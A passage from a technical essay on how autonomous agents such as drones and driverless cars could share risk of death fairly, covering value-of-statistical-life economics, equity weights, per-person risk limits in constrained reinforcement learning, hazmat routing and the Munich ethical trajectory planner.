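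The White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke that edition and reinstate the 2003 edition, which has no such formula. OMB did so on 12 February 2025, according to the White House list of memoranda. The order was part of a new president's deregulation programme, so the reversal is poor evidence about whether the weights were sound.

### Willingness to pay

Economists usually value safety by what people would pay for it. If each of 100,000 people would pay £16.50 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which British officials call the value of a prevented fatality. It applies to small changes in risk and does not describe what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

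Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, give the standard formula for one person:

VSL = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)]

Here c is the person's wealth and p is the probability of survival. The person's utility is u(c) if they live and v(c) if they die, where v(c) is the value they place on leaving money to others. u′(c) and v′(c) are the extra utility from one more pound in each case. The numerator is the utility the person gains by surviving, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more pound.

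Wealth increases the VSL because a richer person has more to lose by dying and usually values an extra pound less. If utility is the square root of wealth and bequests have no value, the formula reduces to 2c/p, so someone with four times the wealth has four times the VSL. An agent that used each person's own VSL would have a reason to route dangerous journeys through poor districts.

The formula also assigns a higher VSL to people already in danger. Someone with a 50% chance of survival has twice the VSL of an equally wealthy person who is almost certain to live, because money is less useful to a person who will probably die. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. An example from Adler and colleagues shows that it does not always favor equalizing risks. Two people with equal wealth each start with a 30% chance of survival. One policy changes their chances to 10% and 90%, and another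 to 40% and 60%. Both policies have the same number of expected survivors, but on seemingly plausible assumptions the first, less equal policy is worth 687 units of money and the second 232.

### One value for everyone

Government agencies almost always use a single average value of a statistical life (VSL). Adler and colleagues report that the public very strongly resists varying it by wealth. American officials rejected a higher figure for airline passengers, who were richer than average, even though the passengers would also have paid for the extra safety. A lower figure for older people in air pollution rules met a similar reaction.

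Explaining the 2023 circular, OMB said that the VSL should not depend on the income of the people a rule protects. Some commentators objected that this conflicts with Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Their objection has some force when the people who benefit from a rule also pay for it. If a rule costs poor tenants £1.65 million in higher rents for each death it prevents among them, and they would be willing to pay only £1 million to prevent it, the rule makes them worse off by their own judgement. The objection is much weaker for a pedestrian near a driverless car, because the operator and its customers pay for her safety.

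OMB's defence also relied on a link between the VSL and income weights. If a person's VSL rises with income to the power θ, and the weight falls with income to the power η, the weighted value is proportional to

income^(θ − η)

When θ and η are equal, the two effects cancel and everybody's life has the same weighted value. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* disputes the assumption that they cancel completely. If θ were 1 and η were 1.4, for example, the life of a person on half the median income would have a weighted value about 1.32 times that of a person on the median income.

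A designer who starts from one value for everyone should therefore not routinely multiply it by the income weight. That would make the same person count 2.46 times as much, although the formula's only justification is that she needs money more, which doesn't imply that her death is worse. Someone could still defend the extra weight as priority to the worse off, but that is a separate moral claim, which η does not measure.

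### Social welfare functions

Adler and colleagues consider a planner who replaces willingness to pay with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks policies by people's wellbeing. A utilitarian function adds everyone's expected utility. A prioritarian function first transforms utility with a concave function g, so that gains to the badly off count for more. The planner can apply g to people's expected utility (ex ante) or to their final utility (ex post).

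The table applies their formulas to the square-root example. It shows the weight given to a small reduction in each person's risk, compared with that for someone with ordinary wealth who is almost certain to survive.

| Rule | Four times the wealth | 50% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 2 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, g(x) = log x | 1 | 2 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, g(x) = −1/x | 0.5 | 4 |
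| Ex post prioritarian, g(x) = √x | 1.41 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule still favours the rich person, because they have a more comfortable life to lose. Prioritarian rules need not, because the extra weight they give the poor person can match or outweigh that difference. Only some ways of valuing safety therefore favour the rich, and a planner who cares about wellbeing can choose one that does not.

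The rules in the table value every reduction in risk equally only under special assumptions. The utilitarian rule does so, for example, if surviving adds the same fixed amount to everyone's utility, however rich they are. An agent that minimises expected deaths could rest on that assumption. But a rule that gives extra weight to people already in danger cannot also value every reduction equally, so a designer who wants to distinguish policy A from policy B by weighting risks has to give up equal value.

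### Objections to weights

Critics often call weights arbitrary. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting future benefits cites estimates of η from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0, although the Green Book itself uses 1.3 for weights. Across the range of estimates, the weight runs from 2 to 2.83 for a person on half the median income, and from 10 to about 32 for someone on a tenth of it. In *Advice on guidance*, a peer review of the draft American circular, Blomquist recommended showing how costs and benefits fall on different groups but basing the primary estimates on conventional market values.

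However, unweighted analysis also has weights. Adler and colleagues show that, for small changes, adding up willingness to pay is equivalent to adding up utilities with larger weights for people who need money less. In the square-root example, a person with four times the wealth has twice the weight. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, described ignoring the declining value of money as a "clear empirical flaw". This is a good reply for income, because none of the Treasury's estimates of η is close to zero. It is less helpful for risk, because there is no comparable evidence on whether k should be 50 or 5,000. Publishing results for several values would at least show which decisions depend on the choice of k.

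Critics also argue that redistribution belongs in the tax system. Suppose a flood scheme costs £200,000 and prevents £100,000 of damage to homes whose owners have half the median income. A weight of 2.46 raises the benefit to £246,000, so the scheme passes. But taxpayers could instead give the owners £150,000 in cash, which would leave each group £50,000 better off than under the scheme. The critique of OMB's weights warns that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient.

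The cash alternative helps the owners only if somebody pays them, and taxation has costs too. More importantly, tax officials cannot compensate a person who has died, and they don't know who lives beside a robot's blind corner. The argument from taxation is therefore much stronger against income weights for property than against weights for existing risk.

Weights can also require personal data. An agent that weighted strangers by income would have to identify them or guess from their clothes, and both seem worse than leaving income out. The Treasury's method needs only the median income of a group, so a designer could use district figures when planning routes. This is less accurate, since a group's median is a weak guide to the incomes of its poorest members, and Blomquist warns that estimates are hard to make for groups with little data. Weighting people by the risk they already face requires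 an estimate of each person's danger, but so does a cap.

Lastly, weights treat people differently according to who they are. Adler and colleagues note that American health law prohibits some measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. A rich passenger could fairly resent a car that counted her death as 0.41 of someone else's. But the Treasury reminds British public bodies that they have a legal duty to consider how to advance equality for protected groups, which they can't do if they ignore people's characteristics.

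It helps to attach weights to positions rather than to named people. Adler and colleagues criticise Baker and others' proposal to give each person a fixed weight based on their starting position. Suppose Ann has a utility of 1 and a weight of 1, while Bob has a utility of 2 and a weight of ½. The total is 2. If they swap places, the total becomes 2.5, although an impartial planner should be indifferent to the swap. The sum of squared risks passes this test because it stays the same if Ann and Bob swap risks. A weight for pedestrians can pass too, provided that everyone gets it when they walk and loses it when they ride.

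### Comparing caps with weights

However large a weight is, a big enough benefit to other people can still justify the risk, whereas a cap forbids some risks whatever others would gain. If a designer gives the named person under policy A a weight of 100, her yearly risk of 10% counts as ten deaths, or £16.5 million at HSE's 2008 value. If the designer also values time at £10 an hour, saving 99 million passengers a minute each is worth the same amount. A fleet that makes a million journeys a day would reach that total in 99 days, and the agent would then accept policy A.

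Unlike a cap, a weighted sum rewards every reduction in risk below the limit, and it can give the largest reward for protecting the people in most danger. It also avoids a sudden jump at the limit, where a cap can require enormous spending to remove a tiny excess.

If every available action breaks the limit, as might happen when a car's brakes fail, a simple cap rejects them all without ranking them, whereas a weighted sum still identifies the least bad one. A designer can combine the two by minimising the weighted sum among the actions that respect the cap, or among all actions if none do. The British framework similarly combines its upper limit with the ALARP duty.

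## Writing per-person limits and weights into an agent's objective

To combine a cap with equity weights, a designer has to express both through the rewards and costs an agent learns from at each step. Researchers have long studied reinforcement learning agents with several goals, so most of the methods needed already exist. The designer can treat the harm to each exposed person as a separate goal.

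### A separate cost for each person

An agent's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. A constrained MDP adds quantities, called costs, that the agent must keep below stated limits. Chow and colleagues set a single limit on total cost. To protect people separately, the designer needs a cost for each person.

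Let hᵢ(s, a) be the probability that person i dies because the agent takes action a in state s. Over a year of T steps, the expected harm to person i under policy π is

Jᵢ(π) = E[hᵢ(s₁, a₁) + … + hᵢ(s_T, a_T)]

When the risks are small, this is almost exactly the person's yearly risk of death. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) define a very similar model, the multi-stakeholder MDP, which gives everyone affected by the agent their own reward function. They note that it is equivalent to the multi-objective MDP that researchers use for agents with several goals.

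Expected harms are easy to work with because mixing policies averages the harms in the same proportions. If the agent follows one policy on half the days and another on the rest, each person's Jᵢ is the average of its values under the two policies.

### Four objectives

A designer can use these Jᵢ, and the distribution of total deaths, in at least four ways.

- Individual limits require Jᵢ(π) ≤ δᵢ for every person i, while the agent minimises something else, such as travel time or total risk.
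- A societal limit requires P(N or more deaths) ≤ C/N^α for every N.
- A weighted sum has the agent minimise w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π).
- A generalised Gini objective sorts the risks from highest to lowest, J₍₁₎ ≥ J₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ J₍ₙ₎, and has the agent minimise g₁J₍₁₎ + … + gₙJ₍ₙ₎, where g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … ≥ gₙ.

A generalised Gini objective assigns weights by rank of risk, not by person, so the person at greatest risk gets the largest weight, g₁. If Ann and Bob swap risks, the total stays the same. With equal weights the objective is the average risk, and with all the weight on g₁ it is the highest risk. Most of the literature applies the function to benefits and sorts them from lowest to highest, as Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) do in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026)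 equivalently defines the function as the minimum weighted sum over every way of matching weights to people, which becomes the maximum when the function is applied to risks.

The table applies the four objectives to the policies for a hundred people. The individual limit is 0.1%. The societal limit has C = 0.1 and α = 2. It is set looser than the British line for single deaths because all four policies would fail that line. The Gini weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

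| | A: named person | B: lottery | C: independent | D: all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual limit | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Societal limit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gini objective | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only B and C meet both limits. D fails the societal limit because it has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 people, a hundred times the permitted 0.001%. This limit applies to total deaths over the period, whereas an FN curve counts each accident separately.

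A weighted sum or Gini objective ranks policies but doesn't forbid any. The Gini objective puts A last whoever the named person is, while a weighted sum does so only if the designer gives that person a high weight. If her weight is 2 and everyone else's is 1, A scores 0.2 and the other policies score 0.101. If her weight is 0.5, A scores 0.05 and the others score 0.0995, so the agent would choose A.

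Designers can sometimes rank policies without agreeing on the Gini weights. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) use a test for this in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. Applied to risks, it compares the highest risk under each policy, then the sum of the two highest, and so on. If one policy's sum is never higher than another's and is lower at some stage, that policy is at least as good for every choice of decreasing weights. B, C and D all beat A on this test because their sums rise from 0.001 to 0.1, while A's sum is 0.1 from the start.

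### A drone and two households

Suppose a delivery drone can take a northern or a southern route. If it always flies north, household X faces a yearly risk of death of 3 in a million and household Y faces none. If it always flies south, Y faces 5 in a million and X faces none. The designer limits each household's risk to 2 in a million, so neither route alone is acceptable.

Now let the drone fly north on a fraction q of its trips. In millionths, X's risk is 3q and Y's is 5(1 − q). The limits require

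3q ≤ 2, so q ≤ 66.7%

5(1 − q) ≤ 2, so q ≥ 60%

Any share between 60% and 66.7% therefore complies. The total risk, 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q, falls as q rises, so the best choice is to fly north on two trips in three.

| Rule | Trips north | Risk to X | Risk to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Limit of 2 for each household | 66.7% | 2 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Gini objective, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 62.5% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 3.75 |

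The limit raises total risk by 22%. For a company with 10,000 such pairs of households, expected deaths would rise from 0.03 to about 0.037 a year, or one extra death every 150 years. The Y households' risk rises by more than the total does, from zero to 1.67, because the X households' risk falls by 1. The earlier sections discuss the moral question of whether it is fair to add this risk to protect the X households.

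Optimising the Gini objective makes the two risks equal if the weight on the higher risk is more than 5/3 of the weight on the lower one. Below that ratio, the optimal policy is to always fly north. The Lorenz test can't rank this policy against the mixed ones, because always flying north has a lower total risk but each mixed policy has a lower maximum risk.

The limits also force the drone to vary its route, because a rule that always picks the same route in the same situation can't comply. The drone must either choose at random or remember its earlier trips and fly south every third time. Siddique, Li and Cao prove that under a Gini objective some randomised policy is at least as good as any fixed one, and some policy with memory is at least as good as any without. They don't prove that randomising or remembering is strictly better.

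Limits can also rule out every option. The most even split gives each household a risk of 1.875 in a million, so no mix of these routes satisfies a limit of 1.8. The designer would then have to find a third route, make the drone safer or keep it on the ground. A small error in a risk estimate can also hide the fact that no mix is acceptable. If the northern route's true risk were 3.4 in a million instead of 3, X's limit would require q to be at most 58.8%, and no share of northern flights would satisfy both households' limits.

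### Multipliers as weights

Learning algorithms commonly turn a limit into an adjustable penalty. If c(π) is the cost the agent would minimise anyway, the algorithm uses the Lagrangian

c(π) + λ₁[J₁(π) − δ₁] + … + λₙ[Jₙ(π) − δₙ]

Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. The agent changes its policy to reduce the whole expression, while the algorithm raises λᵢ when person i's risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. Chow and colleagues proved that algorithms of this kind converge to a locally optimal policy for a problem with a single constraint, assuming among other things that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit.

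The limits δᵢ are constants, so at any moment the agent is minimising c(π) plus the sum of everyone's risks, each weighted by λᵢ. If c(π) is the total risk, person i's equity weight is 1 + λᵢ, which results from the limits and was never chosen by the designer.

In the drone example, the agent will mix the two routes only if it has no reason to prefer either one:

3(1 + λ_X) = 5(1 + λ_Y)

Y's risk is below the limit, so λ_Y is zero and λ_X is 2/3. X's risk therefore counts 1.67 times as much as Y's. λ_X is also the rate at which total risk falls as X's limit rises, so raising that limit from 2 to 2.3 would reduce total risk by 2/3 × 0.3, or 0.2.

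Prashanth and Fu point out a similar relationship for limits on variance. A designer who sets such a limit doesn't have to choose a risk-aversion parameter, because the limit determines its value. The limit is also often more intuitive. The same is probably true here. Residents can discuss whether a risk of 2 in a million is too high more easily than whether somebody's weight should be 1.67.

But the designer can't drop the limit and keep only the weight. With a weight of exactly 1.67, both routes and every mix of them score 5. With a slightly lower weight the drone always flies north, and with a slightly higher one it always flies south. The algorithm finds the right mix only because it keeps adjusting the multiplier. When the drone flies north, X's risk is 1 above the limit and the multiplier rises by one step; when it flies south, X's risk is 2 below the limit and the multiplier falls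 by two steps. The multiplier stays level on average only if the drone flies north twice as often as south. An engineer who stopped training and saved the latest policy could end up with a drone that always flies south.

Multipliers also add no weight to people whose risk is below the limit. The agent therefore has no incentive to reduce their risk further unless c(π) includes expected deaths, which gives everyone a weight of at least 1.

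### Averages and outcomes

A designer who uses a fairness function such as the Gini objective must also decide whether to apply it ex ante, to each person's average harm, or ex post, to each possible outcome before averaging. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes averaging first as standard and gives an example in which the order changes which of two policies is preferred. One policy has a better average on both objectives, but it scores zero in every run when the function is applied before averaging.

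The order greatly affects the Gini objective with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but does not affect a plain weighted sum.

| Gini score, lower is better | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Outcomes first | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

When the agent averages first, A is the only bad policy. When it evaluates outcomes first, the ranking is the same as under Fleurbaey's criterion, with D best and A and B equal. The drone would then fly north every time, because almost every year with a fatal accident would have only one, and all such years would score the same. A designer who wants to protect the named person therefore needs to average first.

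The two are easy to confuse in practice. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats each reward as belonging to a different user and evaluates outcomes before averaging. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this order can't guarantee fairness and say that they average first. However, their main theorem shows that the reward they train on adds up to the expected value of the fairness function, so they also evaluate outcomes first. An agent trained on that reward would score B the same as A.

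Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that some problems require several orders at once. Their example is a company with three workers and three daily tasks that involve a toxic substance. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus noise. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a 30-day month and then levels off.

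An agent that evaluated each month's outcome rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, although some sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. An agent that averaged over months rotated the two skilled workers but, in the paper's word, "sacrificed" the third, who was the least skilled. A third agent, trained on all the timescales together, gave that worker the most toxic task even more often. The worker's average daily dose on that task is 0.8 × 70 = 56, more than twice the daily threshold.

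Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more workers or better protection, because it can't keep everyone safe. That seems right, but only just, since ignoring the noise, a rotation exists that keeps all three workers' average monthly doses to about 406. The objective is also part of the problem, because it adds up harms that level off. Once one worker is far above the threshold, a further dose adds almost nothing to the total harm, so the agent does best by giving that worker the rest. The sum of everyone's CVaR in the hundred-person example led to policy A for the same reason. An agent that minimised the largest dose would have no such incentive. The experiment is a small illustration with three runs per method, but the flaw could affect any sum of harms that level off.

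### Remembering past exposure

Fairness over time often depends on history, which an ordinary MDP policy ignores. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both plans give the countries equal totals, but the first leaves the second country without vaccine for two months. They therefore distinguish long-term fairness, assessed only at the end, from periodic fairness, assessed at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed at every step.

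An agent can account for past rewards by including them in its state. Siddique, Li and Cao describe an agent that has earned 10 for one user and 0 for another. It can now give the second user 10, or give both users 5. With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other, an agent that looks only at the next reward scores these options 2 and 5 and chooses the even split. If it includes past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so it gives the second user 10.

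The drone could keep a similar record of the risk it has placed on each household. If storms closed the northern route for a month, the drone would fly north more often once it reopened, to make up for the risk it had placed on Y. Making up for past imbalances is more questionable for risk than for vaccine, because a household that gets through a dangerous month without an accident is no worse off. The record matters if the designer wants equal chances over the whole year or sets a yearly limit.

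A record of all past events can become too large to learn from. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually forgetting the past, which keeps the record at a fixed size however long the agent runs. For a yearly limit L, the drone might multiply each household's balance by 364/365 every day, add the day's new risk, and keep the balance at or below L. A steady risk of L/365 a day stays within this limit, but the drone could also impose a risk of L on the first day and L/365 on each day after that, which adds up to almost 2L in the first year. A designer who uses this method should therefore set a lower limit or also cap each day's risk.

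### Routing hazardous materials and drones

Transport planners faced a similar problem with trucks carrying dangerous chemicals. If every truck takes the route with the lowest total risk, the same places bear the danger each time. In *Modeling equity of risk in the transportation of hazardous materials*, Gopalan, Kolluri and colleagues (1990) looked for a set of routes that keeps total risk low and spreads it fairly among zones. They found that varying the routes could achieve a high degree of equity with a modest increase in total risk. The drone's 22% increase is invented, but their result suggests that real networks can offer a similar trade-off.

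*On green routing and scheduling problem* (2012) describes the usual constraint in this literature:

|rᵢ − rⱼ| ≤ ε for any two zones i and j

where rᵢ is the risk in zone i. In the drone example the difference is |8q − 5|, and setting ε at 1/3 leads to the same choice as the limit of 2, with two trips in three going north. The two rules differ in general. A limit on differences allows everyone's risk to be high, as long as nobody's is much higher than anybody else's. It can also require levelling down. If one zone beside a depot faces an unavoidable risk of 3 and ε is 1, every other zone must face a risk of at least 2.

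Planners can reduce this problem by comparing only zones near the route, as Gopalan, Batta and Karwan did in *The equity constrained shortest path problem*. *The maximin HAZMAT routing problem* (2015) notes that their method adds up the risk to all zones near each road and could count some people twice. An individual limit avoids comparing zones, but it also depends on an accurate count of who lives where.

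*Equitable Sequencing of a Given Set of Hazardous Materials Shipments* observes that routes chosen by the 1990 method are fair once every shipment has arrived, but that the risk may be shared very unevenly halfway through, when an accident could already have happened. If the drone flew north for eight months and then south for four, X would have borne its whole year's risk before Y bore any. Alamdari and colleagues made the same point with vaccines more than thirty years after the routing model.

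Drone planners have concentrated on how many people are underneath. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace*, estimated the risk of death across part of Seoul from hourly data on where people were, and closed airspace where the risk was above an acceptable level. During the day, the closed areas clustered around shops and offices. A map based on where people live gave different results.

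Hourly data make the estimate of total risk more accurate, but population density doesn't show whether the same people are underneath every day. Suppose a drone can fly over 1,000 office workers or over ten houses with one person at home in each, and a flight over either place puts the same risk on everyone below. Flying over the houses creates a hundredth of the total risk but puts all of it on the same ten people every day. A planner would need a yearly risk limit for each place to detect this problem.

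### Results from fair reinforcement learning

Recent experiments show that agents can learn to share benefits more evenly, at least in simple simulations. Siddique, Li and Cao tested three methods on three tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat; gathering gold, gems and stones on a small grid; and advertising seven products in an online shop. Their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three tasks, compared with three standard multi-objective methods.

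In the wildlife task, adding a memory of past rewards improved the results, and randomising improved them further. In the gathering task, the method with both had the best Gini score even though its results were less equal, because a Gini objective rewards efficiency as well as equality and this method collected more in total.

In their other 2026 paper, Siddique and his co-workers avoid the expense of retraining by leaving a trained agent unchanged and adjusting its choices while it runs. A separate network estimates how much each action would improve fairness, given what each user has already received. The system then multiplies the original probability of each action by a factor that grows with this estimate. In the wildlife task, the adjusted agents had the most equal results of all those tested, and their total reward remained competitive.

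The results were much worse in a task with four crops on a 10 × 10 grid. The table shows these results for one learning algorithm, PPO.

| PPO agent | Total reward | Reward from the worst-served crop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted while running | 804 | 0.03 |
| Retrained with the Gini objective | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total reward and made the rewards somewhat more equal by a standard measure of spread. The worst-served crop still got almost nothing, probably because multiplying can't do much for an action that the original agent almost never takes. Retraining helped this agent greatly but also greatly reduced its total reward. It didn't help the agents that used two other algorithms, whose worst-served crops stayed at or below 0.05.

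If the crops were people, the worst-off person would benefit little from the improvement in the measure of spread. A designer should therefore check the highest individual risk directly, even if an overall fairness score has improved.

Michailidis and colleagues worked on a more realistic problem, planning transport in Xi'an and Amsterdam. Their method outperformed common alternatives, especially when there were many objectives. This result is encouraging because an agent with a separate limit for each person would have a great many objectives.

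Even so, this work is some way from protecting bystanders. The users in these tasks are species, crops, products or parts of a city, and most of them receive rewards often enough for an agent to learn from experience. An agent can't learn this way about deaths that should happen less than once in a billion encounters.

### One limit shared by many encounters

A yearly limit has to cover everything that happens to a person in a year. Suppose a pedestrian's limit is 1 in a million and she meets automated vehicles 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. If every encounter carries the same risk, each may carry at most

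0.000001 / 7,300 ≈ 0.00000000014

or about 1.4 in 10 billion. If ten operators share the limit equally and each of them meets her 20 times a day, the figure for one encounter falls to 1.4 in 100 billion.

Safety engineers at chemical plants have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the British limits apply to a whole site. Nicholls and Smith describe one method that assumes ten similar events and divides the limit by ten. They also discuss calculating the total risk to a specified worker, which requires knowing how long the worker spends in each area. They call this difficult, time-consuming and "unlikely to be correct".

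No operator could confirm a risk of 1.4 in 10 billion by observation. After m encounters without a death, the highest risk consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/m. The operator would therefore need about 22 billion encounters without a death. A fleet with a million encounters a day would take 60 years to reach that number, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

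Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because at the permitted risk an algorithm that learned only from simulated deaths would get about one example in every 7 billion encounters. The designer has to break the risk into parts that are easier to estimate, such as the chance that a sensor misses a pedestrian, the chance of a collision if it does, and the chance that the collision is fatal. Multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors. If each of three estimates is too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of eight.

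An agent that optimises against such estimates will tend to worsen the problem by favouring options whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose ten routes are equally dangerous but the estimates are noisy. The agent will choose the route with the lowest estimate, which is probably the one whose danger it has underestimated most. Designers can allow for this by using the upper end of each estimate's plausible range, though that forbids some safe routes.

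### Keeping accounts without identifying people

Somebody also has to track how much of each person's limit the operators have used. The simplest arrangement gives each operator a fixed share, so none needs to know what the others are doing. This wastes the shares of operators who rarely visit a street and leaves nothing for newcomers unless the regulator divides the limit again. A shared account held by a city or regulator would be more efficient, but rival companies would have to report their risks honestly and calculate them in the same way. Otherwise, an operator that underestimated its risks could use more than its share.

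An exact account of each person's risk would also require agents to recognise people. When a robot passes a woman at nine o'clock, its records don't show whether another company's robot passed her at eight. Tracking faces or phones could show this, but it would mean recording people's movements to protect them from a very small risk of death. Many people would reasonably refuse this. The account would also leave out anyone the system failed to recognise.

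A limit on each encounter needs no names or records. If the risk in every encounter stays within 1.4 in 10 billion, anyone who has 20 or fewer a day is within the yearly limit. A street trader who has 200 a day could face ten times the yearly limit. Setting the encounter limit for the trader would protect everyone but make the rule ten times stricter for the whole city.

Keeping a risk account for each place is a reasonable compromise. Operators would report the risk they add to each stretch of street, and the city would apply the limit to a hypothetical person who stands there all day, as Dutch regulators do around factories. This would protect the trader without storing information about individuals, but like the Dutch risk maps, it would be less accurate for people who move around.

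The city could cover some of these people by adding hypothetical people of the kind HSE uses, such as a courier who cycles through the centre all day or a child who walks to a particular school. It could work out each one's yearly risk from the accounts for the streets on their route. This would still be an estimate for a type of person, so the risk to a resident with an unusual life might exceed the limit without anyone knowing. A designer who promises that nobody's risk will exceed 1 in a million should therefore say which hypothetical people the calculation covers.

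## What the driving experiments show

Several research groups have included other people's risk in the objective of a simulated car's planner, the software that chooses and continually revises the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich. One later group has criticised this planner, and another has trained a learning agent on a version of its cost function.

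### How the Munich planner chooses a path

The planner repeats four steps.

1. It generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and calculates the risk that each path creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk cannot reach the top level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
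4. It drives the first moment of the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm it would cause, H. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. H runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury, according to a formula based on American crash reports. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes the person's speed:

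Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the collision angle. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner also uses separate constants for people not enclosed by a vehicle, but it ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics. Vulnerable road users therefore count for more in the average risk only because a collision would injure them more.

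The planner scores a path by the highest value of p × H along it. Adding up the values from every moment would overcount the risk, because a car that is likely to hit a cyclist now is also likely to be near her a tenth of a second later. But the maximum does not reflect how long the danger lasts, so a path that keeps the car dangerously close to a cyclist for three seconds can score the same as one that does so for half a second.

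The maximum acceptable risk applies to each manoeuvre separately, so it does not limit the risk that builds up for one person over many journeys. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, the car has to stay behind her, however much time it loses. The planner weighs risk together with speed and comfort when at least one path is fully valid, and otherwise chooses the least bad path by risk alone.

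Geisslinger and his co-workers leave the value of the cap to public debate. They suggest how safe human drivers are now as a first indication, but expect people to demand that automated cars be considerably safer.

### Four terms in the cost of risk

The planner's risk cost has four terms, based on the risks R₁, …, Rₙ to the n road users.

- The average risk is J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- The equality term, J_E, is the average difference in risk, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, over all pairs of road users.
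- The worst-harm term is J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1.
- The responsibility term is J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where rᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far person i is responsible for the danger.

The intended formula is

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The preprint misprints the last term as w_B·J_B, which would cancel the first term and remove average risk from the cost. The accompanying text makes clear that J_R belongs there.

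J_R has a more serious problem, because the preprint divides the average-risk term by n but not the responsibility term. Suppose there are four road users and one of them has a responsibility of 0.5. The total weight on her risk in these two terms is w_B(1/4 − 1/2), or −w_B/4. A negative weight rewards the planner for putting her in more danger, which Geisslinger and his co-workers say their design never does. They presumably meant to divide J_R by n as well, which would make the weight w_B(1 − rᵢ)/n, which is always positive.

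With that correction, responsibility works like an equity weight of 1 − rᵢ on a person's contribution to the average. The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. It calculates the area a road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and holds them responsible for a collision outside it. It also assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility for their mass and speed, even when they are driven well. Finally, a driver who runs into the vehicle in front bears more responsibility than the driver ahead, because the one behind had more room to avoid the collision.

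One purpose of the term is to deter people who would step in front of an automated car because they know it will stop. This could work only if pedestrians knew and cared about the rule, and anyone not deterred by the danger of being hit seems unlikely to be deterred by the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues also admit that their planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. They leave the size of rᵢ for each violation to future research.

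The worst-harm term ignores probability. Its designers trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should choose the institutions under which its worst-off members do best. But the term measures the worst injury that could happen on a path, and the person who might suffer that injury may face a very small risk, while somebody else may be in more danger.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a published comment by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the comment as objecting that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other in some situations.

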